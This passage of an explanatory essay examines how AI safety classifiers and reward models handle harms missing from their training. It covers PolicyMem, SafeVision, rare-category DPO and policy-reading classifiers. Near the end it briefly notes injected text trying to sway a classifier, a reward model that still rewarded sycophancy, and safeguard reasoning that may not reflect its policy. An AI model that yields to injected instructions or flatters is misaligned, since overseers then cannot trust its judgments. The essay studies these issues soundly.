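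Classifiers often do worse on a new dataset than on a topic left out of their training. On the WildGuardMix test, the largest version of LEG scored an F1 of 87.7% after training on WildGuardMix, 79.0% after training on Aegis 2.0 and 67.5% after training on ToxicChat, a set of requests to a public chatbot. The datasets differ in wording, mix of topics and labelling rules, so these figures can't show which difference lowered the scores.

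Even a test on another dataset may contain material similar to the training data. Islam and Surdeanu compared vocabularies and found that about 10% of the Aegis 2.0 test requests were almost identical to a WildGuardMix training request. Training data also affected false alarms. After training on WildGuardMix, the 86-million-parameter version raised false alarms on 5.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 40.0% after training on Aegis 2.0.

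### Removing a whole list of policies

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, ran a larger test, in which they left out an entire dataset together with its list of forbidden content. PolicyMem turns the written description of each policy into eight directions in a space of 256 dimensions. It turns each exchange between a user and a chatbot into a vector $z$ of length one in the same space. The score for policy $p$ is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along that policy's directions:

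$$e_p = \lVert U_p^{\top} z \rVert^2$$

where the columns of $U_p$ are the policy's directions. As a small example, take a space of three dimensions and a policy that occupies the first two. An exchange at (0.6, 0, 0.8) scores 0.36, and one at (0.1, 0.1, 0.99) scores only 0.02.

The system compresses 77 policies into directions that take up only 0.6 megabytes. The part that makes the final decision receives only seven numbers that summarise the scores, such as the highest and the average, without the exchange or the policies. An objection that doesn't change the score for any stored policy therefore can't affect the decision.

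The team used five datasets, each with a list of 11 to 20 policies. They trained on four, then ranked the fifth dataset's responses by their highest score on any remaining policy. The AUROC averaged 0.930, compared with 0.958 when all five datasets were used for training. The chance that an unsafe response ranked below a safe one therefore rose from 4.2% to 7.0%.

That is a small loss, but the lists overlap. BeaverTails, one of the five, has policies on violence, privacy and hate, and WildGuardMix has categories for all three. The closest pair is BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that the same group released both and that they overlap substantially. Leaving out SafeRLHF therefore removes one way of dividing up harm but leaves many of the same harms in the training data.

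A theorem in the *PolicyMem* paper makes the same limit explicit. It guarantees that an exchange's highest score on the stored policies is at least its score on the missing policy minus the distance between that policy and the nearest stored one. If the missing policy would have given a score of 0.6 and the nearest stored policy is 0.1 away, some stored policy must give at least 0.5. If the nearest stored policy is 0.7 away, the theorem guarantees nothing. A policy against naming the dead would probably also be too far from the stored policies for the theorem to guarantee anything.

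Bei and colleagues also caution that good separation on every dataset doesn't mean that one threshold will work for all of them.

The team also added the Aegis 2.0 policies to PolicyMem using only their written descriptions, with no labelled Aegis examples. Detection of unsafe responses reached 92% of the level achieved by training on all the datasets. But PolicyMem's mean average precision for identifying which policy a response violated was 0.271, where 1 would be perfect. Fifty labelled examples per policy raised this precision to 93% of the level achieved with full training.

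The old policies may have done most of the detection. In the leave-one-out test, they separated safe from unsafe Aegis responses well without any Aegis policies in the system. Measuring what the new descriptions contributed would require comparing detection with and without them.

### Eight image categories, most of them familiar

In tests with images, too, categories described as new can turn out to be familiar. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier built on a model that reads both images and text. The researchers trained it on about 525,000 images in ten categories, one of which was "safe", then tested it on eight categories they describe as absent from their data: alcohol, bloody scenes, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. For each category, they gave the classifier a definition and four text examples. It did about as well as general-purpose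 models such as GPT-4o, and much better than two specialised safety classifiers.

Of the eight categories used to test SafeVision, only gambling and cults look new. The definitions of its training categories already covered the other six. "Weapons and substance abuse", which had more than 28,000 training images, included alcohol, drugs and guns. "Hate" included bullying, "disasters and emergencies" included fires, and "violence" included injuries. For these six, the test shows that SafeVision can put a narrower label on content it was already trained to treat as harmful. That is useful to a developer who wants finer categories, but it's weak evidence about unforeseen harms.

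Another of the team's tests covers more new kinds of content. Its 15 categories include identity cards, rude gestures and social media profiles, which have no counterpart among the ten training categories. SafeVision was 91.3% accurate on this test, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o. But those three categories make up only about a tenth of the 2,863 images, and almost half the images are harmless, so overall accuracy depends mostly on other content.

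The two-billion-parameter version of SafeVision tended to fall back on its original categories even when it had the new definitions. The eight-billion-parameter version used the definitions and did best with four examples per category, and more examples than that made it worse.

When a model fails, researchers can also mistake a familiar category for a new one. LLaVAGuard, one of the specialised classifiers, scored exactly zero on images of weapons and on images of hanging. Xu and colleagues attribute this to unseen categories, but LLaVAGuard's training categories include both weapons and self-harm. The team searched each model's answer for keywords, so mismatched category names could explain the zero scores.

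### Rare categories in preference training

A category can be present in the training data and still be poorly covered. Kumar and colleagues studied this in versions of three chatbot models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, whose built-in refusals had already been removed. They trained each model with DPO on about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to sort the requests by category and label the trained models' replies as harmful or not.

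The models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test requests in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training requests, and to 16.5% in the other categories. Before training, the rates were between 73% and 94%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Training on a small amount of data therefore reduced harmful responses even in rare categories, but more in common ones.

| Category | Share of training requests | Harmful responses after DPO |
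|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% |
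| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Rarity can't be the only cause. Child sexual abuse was the rarest category and produced no harmful responses, perhaps because the underlying models still represent it as unacceptable. Illegal activity made up a quarter of the training requests, yet the models gave harmful responses to more than a fifth of such requests in the test. The common categories include a mixed group of requests that the sorting model classified as not clearly harmful, and this group has the highest rate of harmful responses. Without it, the rate for common categories would be 13.8%, and the gap between common and rare categories would be wider.

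The figures for political campaigning and professional advice may be high for another reason. Kumar and colleagues cleaned the training pairs by having GPT-4o-mini apply a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. The policy has no heading for campaign material or for advice that only a professional should give, so for the trained models these two categories may have been closer to new rules than to rare examples of old ones. A cleaner experiment would vary the number of training examples in one category and leave the rest unchanged.

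The failure rate also depends on how the model is trained on the examples. The team trained models on the same pairs in order of difficulty, starting with those where the original model's reply resembled the safe one, and updated the reference model between stages. Harmful responses fell to 7.5% for rare categories and 4.4% for common ones.

Accuracy on familiar data did not predict these differences. Qwen3-8B, one of the models, preferred the safe reply in 86.1% of familiar test pairs after ordinary DPO and in 86.0% after a simpler version of the ordered training. On AdvBench, it gave harmful responses to 45.9% of requests after ordinary DPO and to 17.1% after the simpler ordered training.

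These rates are for models whose safety training had been removed. When Kumar and colleagues started from the versions with that training intact, standard DPO left harmful response rates of at most 6.7% on each benchmark. A commercial chatbot would probably have a much smaller gap between rare and common categories, because its earlier training would already cover many of the rare ones.

### The shortage of tests for reward models

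Kumar and colleagues measured what chatbots wrote, so their results don't show how a separate reward model would score replies in a rare category. Few studies directly test reward models on a kind of harm absent from their training. Benchmarks with a safety section don't replace such tests, because they seldom establish which harms a model's training comparisons covered.

*PolicyMem* comes fairly close. Its classifier acted as a reward model for a second model that rewrites unsafe responses. The team trained this second model to prefer rewrites that the classifier scored highly. The training examples came from two of the five datasets, and two other language models then graded the rewrites on all five, giving an average safety grade of 3.98 out of 4. This shows that what the rewriting model learned carried over to other datasets, which as before share many kinds of harm. It doesn't show that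 the classifier would score a new kind of harm correctly.

The reward models trained on bad medical or financial advice, described earlier, are evidence that a preference can spread to other subjects. But that preference was for harm, and an objection to harm may not spread as well. Researchers could test this with the experiment proposed earlier by leaving a kind of harm, rather than a subject, out of the comparison dataset.

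### Classifiers that read the policy

Some developers give the classifier a written policy so that they don't have to label examples for each new rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, whereas the gpt-oss-safeguard models read the policy alongside the text, write out their reasoning and give a decision. A gaming forum could detect posts about cheating, or a review site could screen for fake reviews, without collecting thousands of labelled posts. When the policy changes, the developer edits its wording instead of retraining the model.

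Human judgments are still part of such a system. OpenAI first developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool's model by rewarding it for matching experts' decisions about how policies apply. The policy supplies the rule, and the model's parameters contain a compressed version of how those experts read rules. If the experts all read "demeaning" narrowly, the model may also read it narrowly in a policy whose author meant it broadly.

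OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from a test in which the model applies several policies to one text. An answer counts as correct only if it is right for every policy.

| Model | Texts with every policy right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
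| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

These figures look poor partly because the measure is strict. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right on 47% of texts. The test is also weak evidence about new rules, because it used OpenAI's own collection of texts and policies, which may resemble the ones in training. The extra training clearly helped the two open models, but measuring how far the improvement extends would require a test with policies on unfamiliar subjects.

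ToxicChat allows a rough comparison between written policies and ordinary classifiers. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, given a short handwritten prompt, had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%. Islam and Surdeanu list 82.2% for a much smaller classifier trained on ToxicChat itself, but the largest version of LEG scored only 70.0% or 61.7% after training on other datasets. If the two teams used the same version of the test, a written policy worked almost as well as training on ToxicChat's labels and considerably better than training on labels from other datasets.

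OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model, and may be preferable for complex risks. One explanation is that the labels capture distinctions that the policy's author never wrote down. The model may also misapply distinctions that the policy does contain. The first problem calls for a longer policy and the second for a better model, but the published results don't show which is responsible.

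The computing power required also limits the approach. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner to examine. OpenAI sets these classifiers to catch as much as possible, but if they miss a new kind of violation, it never reaches Safety Reasoner, which could have identified it from the policy.

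Other classifiers that take a written policy as input include DynaGuard (2025) and AdaGuard (2026). AdaGuard scored 89.3% on one test and 71.8% on another, so success with one set of policies does not reliably predict success with another.

None of the tests described so far covers the last row of the table of novelty, an agent's actions. A policy might forbid an agent to delete files without permission. To apply it, a classifier would have to work out from a long record of commands whether anyone gave permission, and each command might look harmless by itself. The record could also contain text from web pages written to influence the classifier. In a test of chatbot use, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b resisted 73% of user messages meant to make it break its developer's instructions, and the smaller version resisted 51%. OpenAI doesn't recommend using these models as chatbots, and it didn't run this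 test on classification. The results are still a reason to check whether instructions hidden in a text can change how these models classify it.

### What a written policy leaves out

A written policy also compresses many judgments, but it preserves different information from a label or a score. For the joke in the running example, a policy could read: "When a user asks sincerely about a religious practice, do not joke about it, because the joke may degrade believers and is unkind to someone who wanted an answer." This sentence preserves two of the annotators' reasons, and a reader can apply it to another religion or add an exception for users who ask for jokes. But it doesn't record that 80 annotators accepted the joke, that 16 of the 20 objectors belong to the religion, or that one of them would have closed the app.

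A policy also omits cases that its author didn't think of. The definitions in one of the SafeVision tests exclude pictures of sumo wrestlers from adult content. Presumably someone added this exception after a classifier or a colleague flagged such a picture. If annotators had labelled enough pictures of sumo, a classifier could have learned the exception without anyone writing it down, whereas a policy's author has to discover each exception, decide that it matters and put it into words.

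The words then need interpretation, and readers can disagree over unclear rules just as annotators do. SafeVision's training categories include "political" content, defined as politicians, ballot boxes, protests or other material that may be used to influence politics. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a news photograph of a protest counts if nobody is using it to campaign, and a classifier's answer may depend on which reading its training favoured.

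Whoever writes the policy also gains power. Under the broad reading, a perfectly accurate classifier would flag every photograph of a protest, and its accuracy would show only that it followed the policy's author. Xu and colleagues based this category partly on the rules of image-generation companies, and also cite reports that Chinese image generators block prompts about Tiananmen Square. When SafeVision's mistakes involved content that the policy didn't define, the team had GPT-4o update the policy without a vote among annotators.

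Labels don't remove this power, since somebody writes the annotators' instructions and chooses how to combine their answers. But if 40% of annotators reject something the developer considers harmless, the dataset records that disagreement, whereas an author can write a policy without asking anyone. The advantage of a published policy is that the people it affects can read it and point to the sentence they want changed, which they can't do with a classifier's parameters.

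### Whether reasons carry over better than lists

A policy can list forbidden content or explain why it is forbidden. Anthropic relies mainly on explanations in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

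A model that has learned the reason for a rule may handle cases the rule doesn't mention. A list with the entry "no jokes about religion" would block an affectionate joke that a believer had asked for and allow mockery of a secular family's mourning customs. Applying the reason behind the entry, that nobody should be belittled when they ask a sincere question, would lead to a better decision in both cases. But a model can apply a reason too broadly, for example by refusing to describe a religion's history of violence because the answer might hurt believers. Firm rules make a model's behavior easier to predict and check, which matters most where a single mistake could be disastrous.

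A direct test of whether reasons help a model judge new kinds of violation would give two copies of the model the same rules, include reasons in only one version, and compare the copies on violations that neither version mentions. The available evidence is less direct. Xu and colleagues varied the examples they gave SafeVision for new categories, from a bare category name to a detailed explanation. The larger model improved as the examples became more detailed, while the smaller one did poorly throughout. But the layout of the examples changed with the level of detail, and the explanations covered why an image belongs to a category, not why the category is forbidden.

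LEG provides somewhat better evidence, because Islam and Surdeanu compared it, trained to identify the words that justified each label, with the same network trained only on safe and unsafe labels. LEG did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on datasets other than the one used for training, by an average of 2.8 percentage points of F1. It showed no average gain on the training datasets' own tests. Learning which words make a request harmful may therefore help a classifier with unfamiliar data, although LEG's training formula also differed in other ways. Highlighted words also give only a limited reason for a label, since they can show that "kill" matters in one request and not in another, but not why anyone objects.

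There is some evidence that a policy's reasons can get lost in training. The reward model described earlier, which was fitted to Gemma's choices under Anthropic's constitution, still rewarded sycophancy. Gemma may have misapplied the constitution, or the reward model may have learned something that merely correlated with Gemma's choices. Either way, the constitution's reasons were compressed twice more, first into choices and then into a score. A classifier that reads the policy each time it judges a text avoids both steps. But OpenAI cautions that the reasoning gpt-oss-safeguard writes out can include statements that don't reflect the policy it was given, so developers have to test its decisions on new cases to find out whether it followed the policy's reasons.
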